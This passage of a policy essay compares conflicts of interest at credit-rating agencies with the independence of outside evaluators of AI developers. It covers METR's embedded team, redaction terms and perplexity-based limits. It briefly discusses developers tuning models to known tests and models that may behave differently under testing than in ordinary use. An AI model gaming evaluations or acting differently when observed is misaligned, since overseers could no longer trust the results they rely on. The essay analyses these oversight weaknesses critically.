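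Manso calls these the soft and the tough outcomes. In his worked example, bankruptcy losses are about 10 percent of the borrower's asset value under the tough outcome and almost nothing under the soft one. A small piece of bad news can also move a borrower from the soft outcome to the tough one, so an accurate rater cuts the grade by several steps at once. He concludes that raters should consider whether the borrower would survive the rating they give. A fee from the borrower might even help by giving the rater a reason to want the borrower to survive, as long as the fee is small compared with the value of the rater's reputation.

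When several agencies rate one company, a contract can tie the interest rate to the lowest or the highest rating. In Manso's model, using the lowest leaves only the outcome with the most defaults, while using the highest leaves only the one with the fewest. But using the highest rating to avoid self-fulfilling downgrades also makes it easier for the company to shop for a favorable rating.

This feedback loop is probably weaker for AI safety ratings. A downgrade that forces a developer to keep a model off the market does not make the model more dangerous. But a long release ban would cut the income that pays for its safety staff, whose work would partly determine the developer's next grade.

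A downgrade to junk would have put Enron, the energy trader, in default under some contracts and forced it to post large amounts of cash under others. *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), a staff report of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, reconstructs almost hour by hour what happened when that downgrade was imminent. By 5 November 2001, Enron had used up its $3 billion credit line, and Moody's and S&P both rated it two notches above junk. Its former president told the investigators that its business model did not exist below investment grade.

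Enron was hoping to merge with Dynegy, another Houston energy company. Moody's thought that Enron could not keep an investment-grade rating without the merger, and that the draft agreement let Dynegy withdraw too easily. Dynegy could withdraw if Enron's rating fell, so a downgrade could have ended the merger that might have made the downgrade unnecessary, much like the loop in Manso's model. On the evening of 7 November a Moody's committee decided to cut Enron's rating to junk.

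A Moody's analyst told Enron of the planned downgrade at about eight the next morning. Within an hour, the chairman and vice chairman of J.P. Morgan Chase had called Debra Perry, a senior Moody's manager, who had never heard from such senior bankers about another company's rating. A Citigroup executive reached the chief executive of Moody's in a taxi. That afternoon, the two banks met with Moody's for three hours without anyone from Enron. J.P. Morgan said it would put another $250 million into Enron, and Dynegy agreed to drop the escape clauses that worried Moody's. Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary then at Citigroup, asked a senior Treasury official to consider calling the rating agencies, but the official declined. That evening, the Moody's committee met again and decided to cut Enron's rating by only one notch, to the lowest investment grade.

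Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. The agencies had kept it at investment grade until four days before.

The Senate staff concluded that Moody's had changed its decision because of new information, not improper pressure. That is believable, since the merger terms did improve. In a single day, the threat of a downgrade got better terms and a promise of new money from the banks, which is roughly what a trigger is for. But the callers were Enron's own bankers, and credit ratings are meant to warn lenders. A downgrade that week would probably have cost them more than an overly generous rating. Even an honest rater that considers new evidence can make the wrong decision if everyone providing the evidence wants the same answer.

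An earlier report, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), found that the rating agencies had not asked probing enough questions about Enron's accounts. The staff blamed poor diligence and did not think the agencies had the conflicts of interest that compromised Wall Street's share analysts.

AIG's case shows that a rating clause can do great harm even when the downgrade is justified. The insurer had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage securities, and many of the contracts let the banks demand more collateral if AIG's own rating fell. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three big rating agencies downgraded AIG. The banks could then demand more than $10 billion in additional collateral, which AIG did not have. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

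AIG was already short of cash, so the downgrade reflected a real problem. It made the shortage unmanageable because so many contracts used the same ratings and their rating clauses took effect together. If D had sold its models to a hundred banks under the C clause's payment term, a single C- from R would let all of them stop paying in the same month.

The agencies had contributed to AIG's trouble long before they downgraded it, by giving high grades to the mortgage securities it insured. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the collapse, concluded that "this crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies" (quoted in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh). The agencies said that only their ratings of such complicated products were inaccurate.

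### Did the agencies protect clients with rating clauses?

That defence can be tested on ordinary corporate loans, which are simple and often carry rating clauses. Before rating a company, Moody's uses its discretion to adjust the company's figures, for example by counting debts kept off the balance sheet, and makes further adjustments for qualitative factors. Kraft (2015), in *Do rating agencies cater?*, found that these adjustments were more favourable to companies whose loan rates depended on their ratings than to other companies. The same was true among companies that had suffered an economic shock.

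The favouritism was weaker near the most closely watched thresholds, including the line between investment grade and junk, and when Fitch also rated the company. In both situations an agency had more reputation to lose, so both results fit the model in which raters weigh favours against the harm of being found out. The second result, though, seems at odds with Becker and Milbourn's finding that Fitch's growth made ratings worse. Perhaps a third rating makes a single lenient grade easier to spot, while competition for clients raises all grades.

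A company that expects good news might choose a rating-based loan because it does not fear a downgrade, so companies with such loans would have fewer downgrades than those without, even if the agencies rated every company fairly. Herpfer and Maturana avoided most of this problem by following the same borrowers over time, using 1,988 loans made to 510 borrowers between 2000 and 2016. Because pricing grids have uneven steps, the next downgrade may cost a company nothing in one year and a great deal in another. Disney, for example, would have paid more after a cut from A to A-, but not after a cut from A+ to A.

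In an average quarter, an agency downgraded 2.57 percent of borrowers. When the next downgrade would raise the interest rate by about an extra 0.12 percentage points (one standard deviation in the sample), the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about 26 percent. Over a year, that would reduce a typical borrower's risk of a downgrade from about 10 percent to about 7 percent. The effect was twice as large in a stricter test that compared each loan only with itself at different times. The downgrades that did happen came about 155 days later.

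Herpfer and Maturana checked several other explanations. The effect was stronger when one agency's rating alone set the interest rate and, in most tests, when the client was potentially more profitable for the agency. Loans with interest rates tied to accounting ratios showed no such effect, as one would expect if the agencies were responding to the cost of a downgrade. The effect also held for companies hit by a sharp fall in commodity prices, which could hardly have hidden their troubles from the agencies. Among companies with the same rating, those facing costlier downgrades were closer to default on a standard measure, so their ratings were less accurate.

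No single test rules out every innocent explanation, as the two economists acknowledge, but it is hard to think of one that fits all the results. Half a million dollars a year is minor for a company that borrows hundreds of millions, yet the agencies still seem to have noticed. It would be rash to extrapolate from that to a release ban worth a thousand times as much. The agencies also still issued most of the costly downgrades.

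S&P settled with the Justice Department over its mortgage ratings in 2015, and Moody's did the same in 2017. Both renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the pattern in corporate loans, which had stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016.

Some of the people who relied on these ratings protected themselves. When a downgrade would cost the borrower one standard deviation more, banks charged interest margins that were higher by about 6 percent of the average margin. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them sooner. The buyers, often mutual funds and loan funds, did not demand the same compensation. People who negotiate a clause can allow for a lenient rater, but those who rely on it later usually don't. The public, which an AI release ban is supposed to protect, can't charge more to make up for that risk.

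*Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2013) found a similar bias in ratings of more complicated securities. After controlling for many credit risks, it found that agencies gave better ratings to European asset- and mortgage-backed securities from issuers that brought them more business.

### Why rating clauses remain in use

Congress responded to the crisis by trying to remove ratings from the law. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with their own standards of creditworthiness. A national bank that wants to buy a bond now has to satisfy itself that the issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments. The rating agencies lost a legal privilege, but the judgement went back to a bank that may be attracted by the bond's high yield. Anthropic's staff were in a similar position when they had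 to judge their own models.

Section 939A does not affect private contracts, and lenders still use rating clauses, although less often than before 2008. When they do, a change in rating moves the loan's interest rate by more than it used to, which suggests that those lenders trust ratings more. The government also returned to ratings during the pandemic, when the Federal Reserve had to decide quickly which companies' bonds it could buy and referred to the agencies' grades in its rules (Mandel 2020, *Credit Rating Agencies*).

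Mandel, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model. He argues that critics can examine the agencies' methods and ratings because both are published. Most buyers want at least two ratings on a bond, which limits shopping, and they demand a higher yield when they suspect a rating is too generous. He also found that in the markets where the agencies performed worst, mortgage-backed securities and related products with higher 2006 ratings still defaulted less often over the next ten years than those with lower ratings.

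That is a fair defence of ratings as information but a weaker defence of rating clauses. An investor can use a ranking even if every grade on it is one step too high, but a clause with a fixed threshold depends on the level of the grade. If R graded every developer half a grade too high, the C clause would miss every developer that belonged just below the line, even if R ranked them all perfectly.

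Rating clauses seem to have worked best when each rating change cost the company little. The prices of thousands of loans like Disney's have risen and fallen with ratings without a lawsuit or a crisis, and the agencies' reluctance to downgrade distorted those prices moderately. The disasters came from clauses that required companies already short of cash to pay a great deal at once.

A newer argument is that issuer-pays survives because it does some good. *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) models a company whose value depends partly on its underlying prospects and partly on the effort of an insider, such as a founder. A rater observes a signal about each. Investors can work out how much effort the insider will make, so a rater that sells to investors reports only on the prospects. The insider may have to sell his shares early and wants their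 price to reflect his work. A rater that sells to the company therefore includes the signal about effort in its grade, and the insider works harder because the share price now rewards effort.

In this model, the rating that tells investors most about the company produces the least effort. A version adapted to debt gives a similar result, because ratings that the borrower pays for make the terms of its next loan depend on what its managers do. The main model concerns what a rater chooses to measure, so it does not address the temptation to report dishonestly that *The Credit Ratings Game* describes.

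The model exposes an ambiguity in the purpose of the C clause. If the clause is meant to make D try harder, its grade should reflect D's effort, which is roughly what the index publishers measure when they count policies and commitments. But a clause meant to keep a dangerous AI model off the market should use the best available estimate of the danger, regardless of D's effort. A single overall letter grade is likely to serve one of these purposes badly.

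### What an AI rater would have to do without

Unlike credit raters, an AI rater would not have thousands of customers, a public record of defaults, or audited accounts to work from.

Herpfer and Maturana needed 22,760 quarterly observations of loans to show that credit rating agencies were lenient toward certain clients. A rater of AI developers could be just as lenient, but there are too few leading developers for anyone to show it statistically. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies twice a year, and at 18 grades a year, a sample of that size would take more than 1,200 years to collect.

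A rater with few clients also has more to lose from offending any one of them. The SEC found that twelve banks accounted for 80 percent of the business in a sample of subprime mortgage securities. The agencies' ratings failed far more badly for these securities than for ordinary corporate lending. The complexity of the products was partly responsible, but raters of AI developers would also face complex products and few clients. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh add that rating quality tends to be lower for new kinds of securities, and that even well-designed incentives can make a rater slow to admit its mistakes.

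The lack of a default record weakens the incentive model even more, because a rater fears for its reputation only if somebody will find out that it lied. In the earlier example, 25 percent of bad bonds defaulted, and the expected cost of lying was $1 million. If only 1 percent of the AI models that deserved a bad grade went on to cause harm that the public could trace to them, the expected cost would fall to $40,000. A lenient rater could keep its reputation for years, because a model that deserved a bad grade but did no visible harm looks the same as one that deserved a good grade. A strict rater could not easily prove itself either, because if the C clause held back a model, nobody would learn what the model would have done.

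Credit rating agencies do not audit the companies they rate, and Enron misled them with its accounts. But an outside auditor had at least reviewed those accounts, and executives who falsify accounts can go to prison. Much of the relevant evidence is also public. For example, raters could see from commodity prices which borrowers were in trouble, whatever their managers claimed. An AI safety rater, by contrast, has to rely mostly on what the developer chooses to disclose.

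## How can an AI developer influence the people who assess it?

Credit-rating agencies were more lenient with borrowers that had more to lose, even though those borrowers could offer them little beyond business. An AI developer has more ways to influence its assessor. It can choose an assessor it likes, decide what that assessor sees, remove passages from the findings, prepare its models for the test and offer jobs to the assessor's staff. Outsiders could see much of this in the autumn of 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI had let evaluators work inside their companies and had argued with them about the terms.

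Embedded evaluators are outsiders with nearly the same access as an employee. Amodei proposed them in an essay on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported the idea. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord, which promises outside auditors. No legal duty yet depends on what an embedded evaluator finds, so the developers have been defending their reputations and secrets rather than their right to release a model.

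### Choosing and paying the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, experts question the evaluators' independence for that reason.

Amodei's essay named METR as a suitable choice, and in October Anthropic announced that it had let in six METR employees. METR had already criticized Anthropic's work, which suggests that Anthropic was not looking only for praise. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the size of the sample, the coarseness of the questions and the way the survey framed them, and thought the results gave little evidence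 about the overall risk.

But a developer makes this choice again for each assessment. According to METR's list of its own work, it published seven assessments of Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring systems between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic could have stopped cooperating after any of them. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise a company's redactions could affect its future access, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of that month's findings. If the C clause let D choose R, D would not need to pressure a strict evaluator. It could let the arrangement lapse and choose a more lenient one.

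Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses and check whether they behave as intended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so losing one evaluation contract would barely affect it. By the reasoning that economists apply to credit raters, Accenture should therefore be hard to influence with money.

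The evaluation fee may influence an evaluator less than its other business with the developer. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring the Claude models to Accenture's business clients and to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them. A damning evaluation would hurt a product that the evaluator recommends to its own customers. Accounting firms have had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

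METR takes no payment for its assessments and relies on donations. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Developers give it free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies sell AI use. During its autumn work at Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data, and it could buy ordinary tokens if it had to. It most needs Anthropic to give it access to unreleased models and internal records, which it could not buy.

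### Access on the developer's terms

Evaluators can test some models without the developer's permission. METR evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, according to its list of evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It could do this because both companies release their weights for anyone to download. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private, so evaluators need the companies to give them access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators of frontier models often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their findings less rigorous. They also point out that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but never specifies what that means.

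Anthropic's terms for the METR team are generous by this standard. The six evaluators have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. They do not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with other companies might leak the architecture, but it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

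OpenAI was more cautious in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the premises. Developers have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

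Limits on an assessor's access to information can determine its verdict, even if nobody lies. During its autumn assessment, METR looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that might stop Anthropic's models from improving further. Its view of them changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detailed information. If Anthropic had stopped supplying it a few weeks earlier, METR might have published a different opinion.

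METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic cancelled the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been harmless, but a developer that can cancel checks can cancel the ones that are going badly, and outsiders can't tell whether that has happened. Under a C clause that covered access, a customer could treat the cancellation as a failing grade. Anthropic had made no such promise, so METR could only disclose the cancellation.

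Even a well-placed evaluator takes some of a developer's claims on trust. In its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions underlying its assessment, but was unable to publish the answers. METR has since asked developers for private interviews with staff, which would let it check some of these assurances without a manager present.

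### Who decides what the public reads

In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they were concerned that the findings would leak trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the difficulty is that the same fact can be a company's most valuable secret and the best evidence that its model is dangerous. A training method that makes models improve much faster is one example.

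On 15 October Anthropic published its answer, a scheme with three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR's embedded team is in the top tier, with employee-like access and similar publishing rights. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may publicly question those redactions without revealing the redacted content.

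The table compares these terms with the OpenAI pilot and with METR's separate study of Anthropic's research, which came out in November.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | Can the developer block publication? | What can it redact? | Can the evaluator disclose the redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot (METR and Redwood) | Internal code, documents, some staff | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | No |
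| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | Not without approval |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | No | Some material | Yes |
| Anthropic, top tier (METR's embedded team) | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | No | Narrow categories set in advance | Yes |
| METR's study of Anthropic's research | Internal data and interviews | Not its main conclusions | Any non-public information | Yes |

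For a rating trigger, a developer's power to block publication is far more dangerous than its power to redact. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. If the C clause named a lowest-tier evaluator as R, D could keep the trigger from firing by refusing to let R publish. Redactions would remove some of the reasons for R's verdict but not the verdict itself. R would be harder to check, but D would still have to hold back its model.

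Readers of an assessment also need to know when something has been left out. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, and the public received a summary. METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose OpenAI's redactions, so readers cannot tell whether the summary lacks detail in places because OpenAI removed material or because there was little to report. The two nonprofits accepted these terms and expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

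Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, reasoning that a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. It admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for the government. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner and has no right to remove passages from the findings.

### METR's November report

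On 5 November METR published its study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that helps to build better AI could suddenly produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The project began before Anthropic invited the embedded team, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms limit redactions to set categories.

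In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Their main evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

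METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and called that guess substantially uncertain. AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months.

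Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR listed what it could not discuss and conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Redactions were less of a problem in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

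Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld exactly what drives the speed-up because it is commercially sensitive and because publishing it might help rivals go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought this was the right decision but was still weighing it.

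The safety reason for the redactions is a good one, because the companies trying to catch up with Anthropic would be the closest readers of a detailed account of how it doubled its pace. But the commercial reason would justify the same redactions, and Anthropic was then preparing for what could have been the largest public share sale ever. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence Anthropic would have released if safety had been its only concern.

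METR published a second document the same day that was less comfortable for Anthropic. In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best guess there was slightly under two, which it suspected was an overestimate, but it conceded that the real speed-up could plausibly be more than twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private numbers for one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

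METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

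Index publishers do not see the private versions of a developer's documents. A panel grading Anthropic on its public documents would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" and had no reason to doubt it.

### Working to the rubric

The sentence in the August report was also true, since 1.97 is less than 2. A company that knows the threshold can choose the indicator, rounding and wording that put it on the favorable side. Google DeepMind's 2.01 in the Safety Index came from a panel it did not control. Anthropic wrote its own sentence, and an evaluator with access to the private figures had to show how close the number was to 2.

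Developers also produce much of the evidence that assessors grade, and their choice of evidence can matter a lot. In informal polls and interviews in the autumn, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving faster by a factor of about two. Both figures could be roughly right, because a researcher may write code twelve times faster and then wait days for an experiment to finish. But a developer could lead with the first figure to look fast or the second to look safe. Anthropic used a survey in February to help argue that the risk was low, and METR's complaint about its framing was partly about this kind of choice.

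A more familiar way to influence assessors is to train a model to do well on known tests. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent progress at other companies comes from tuning to the tests. METR could not decide between the two explanations, even with months of access to one developer. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

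Assessors can also help a developer meet the rubric honestly. METR reviewed an 11 February version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, and then a version dated 3 March. When it published its reviews, METR (2026) said it expected the public report to come to resemble the later version, and that it would publish an updated review if any changes materially affected its opinion. If the later version contained better arguments and evidence, everyone benefited. But a developer might instead learn which sentences its reviewer dislikes and change only those.

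### Staff, donors and shareholders

Critics say METR is too close to Anthropic's employees and financial backers. The concern about employees has some merit. During the November study, a member of METR's team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. Holden Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments with METR before he joined Anthropic. Few people can judge a frontier model, they have often worked together, and developers pay far more than a nonprofit can. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody mentions a job.

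Financial influence is harder to determine. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but some of the largest donors to AI safety research own part of the company. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz invested in it. A nonprofit in this field can easily have donors who would lose money if it destroyed confidence in Anthropic. These donors give because they care about safety, so it is unclear which way they would influence the nonprofit. Anthropic is also in early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which took investment in 2023 from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Salesforce. All four have also invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity does not cover backers that an evaluator shares with Anthropic.

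METR relies mostly on procedure and disclosure to protect its independence. It refuses payment, and it reports when a company has used its right to redact. It disclosed the job offer and had a colleague without that conflict review the team member's work. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team does. These are sensible measures, and the job offer is public only because METR published it. But the measures deal better with one employee's conflict of interest than with METR's need to stay welcome at a handful of companies in order to be useful. METR's best evidence of independence is its record of telling Anthropic things that the company had not told the public.

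### A finding with nothing attached

The November report was only partly unwelcome to Anthropic. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Amodei had argued in September that AI was speeding up its own development and that the industry should slow down, so the finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled supported his case. Investors who were about to be offered shares may not have minded it either. But the finding that the public Risk Report had understated the acceleration was plainly unwelcome, as was the May verdict on the February report, and METR published both.

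Neither finding obliged Anthropic to do anything. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought that the company had already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. But under that policy, the chief executive and McCandlish make the final decision on the risk assessment. McCandlish promised that within weeks the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood. Anthropic's pause of 30 November does not look like a response to METR either, since Amodei called the delay in training a precaution.

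Suppose instead that a contract had barred Anthropic from training its next model once METR found that research was going twice as fast. The estimate from the test scores was 1.9, with 2 well inside the confidence interval. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and the team disagreed among themselves. Anthropic could have got the answer it wanted without corrupting anyone, just by persuading METR to prefer one defensible analysis to another. A great deal of money would have depended on that choice, and anyone who might object would have been unable to see most of the evidence.

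Anthropic might also have refused METR access. The company volunteered for this study but still cancelled one check and redacted most of the best evidence. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had bargained hard over publication, even though they risked only embarrassment and the loss of some secrets. A binding clause could address part of this problem by giving the evaluator a contractual right to the data and counting a refusal against the developer. It would not stop a developer from influencing evaluators through job offers or its choice of whom to invite back.

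## Is a measured number harder to manipulate than a judgement?

An evaluator who hopes for a job or another invitation can give an overly favourable opinion. Tying the developer's duty to a measurement instead might reduce this problem, since Herpfer and Maturana found no sign of leniency in loans whose interest rates depended on accounting ratios. But borrowers prepare their own accounts and can falsify them, as Enron did.

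A numerical version of the C clause would bar D from releasing a model that exceeded a set limit on some test. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly in late November and early December 2026 about which number might work, and each published figures that developers normally keep secret.

### How perplexity works

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, which teaches it to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts after the first stage. Suppose a test text begins "The cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat":

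Model A gave "mat" a probability of 50 percent, so its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.50 = 2. Model B gave "mat" a probability of 25 percent, so its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely words, and a perplexity of 4 to choosing among four. Over a long text, perplexity is an average across all the tokens. Developers usually report its logarithm, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 0.69 for Model A and 1.39 for Model B.

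In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki released the losses of the company's models since 2022. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began solving open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability is about 50 percent, but he does not know what they will be.

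Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Altman called the essay the "most important thing" OpenAI had published in a while, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed such limits. Pachocki named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* pointed out.

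Perplexity has advantages over a letter grade. Anyone who runs the same model on the same text gets practically the same answer, which almost eliminates the variation between gradings that made Google DeepMind's 2.01 a matter of chance. A developer can also measure the loss, from which perplexity is calculated, as soon as pretraining ends and before its staff start using the model, whereas an index publisher has to wait for the company to disclose something. Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has stayed informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

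Pachocki conceded four weaknesses. Training and test data vary between developers, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses progress outside pretraining, especially the written reasoning that greatly improves a model's abilities without reducing its loss. And because some text is unpredictable, the loss has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. As models approach the floor, he expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger jumps in ability. If he is right, a series of evenly spaced limits on loss would permit a bigger jump in ability each time.

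### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of his post, gives the figures behind the first drawback. The capability scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal index, which METR also used in its November study.

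| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher than GPT-4o's, largely because of reinforcement learning. An industry loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

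Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses such gains, so Kaplan's figures mainly show how much it misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noticed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came after pretraining. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have missed almost all of that progress.

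*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's data and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Capability indexes sped up much less. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports one tentative explanation from METR, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Whatever the reason, a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

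The faster pace also matters for anyone negotiating a limit. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the new pace of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with almost a year and a half at the old pace.

### Goodhart's law

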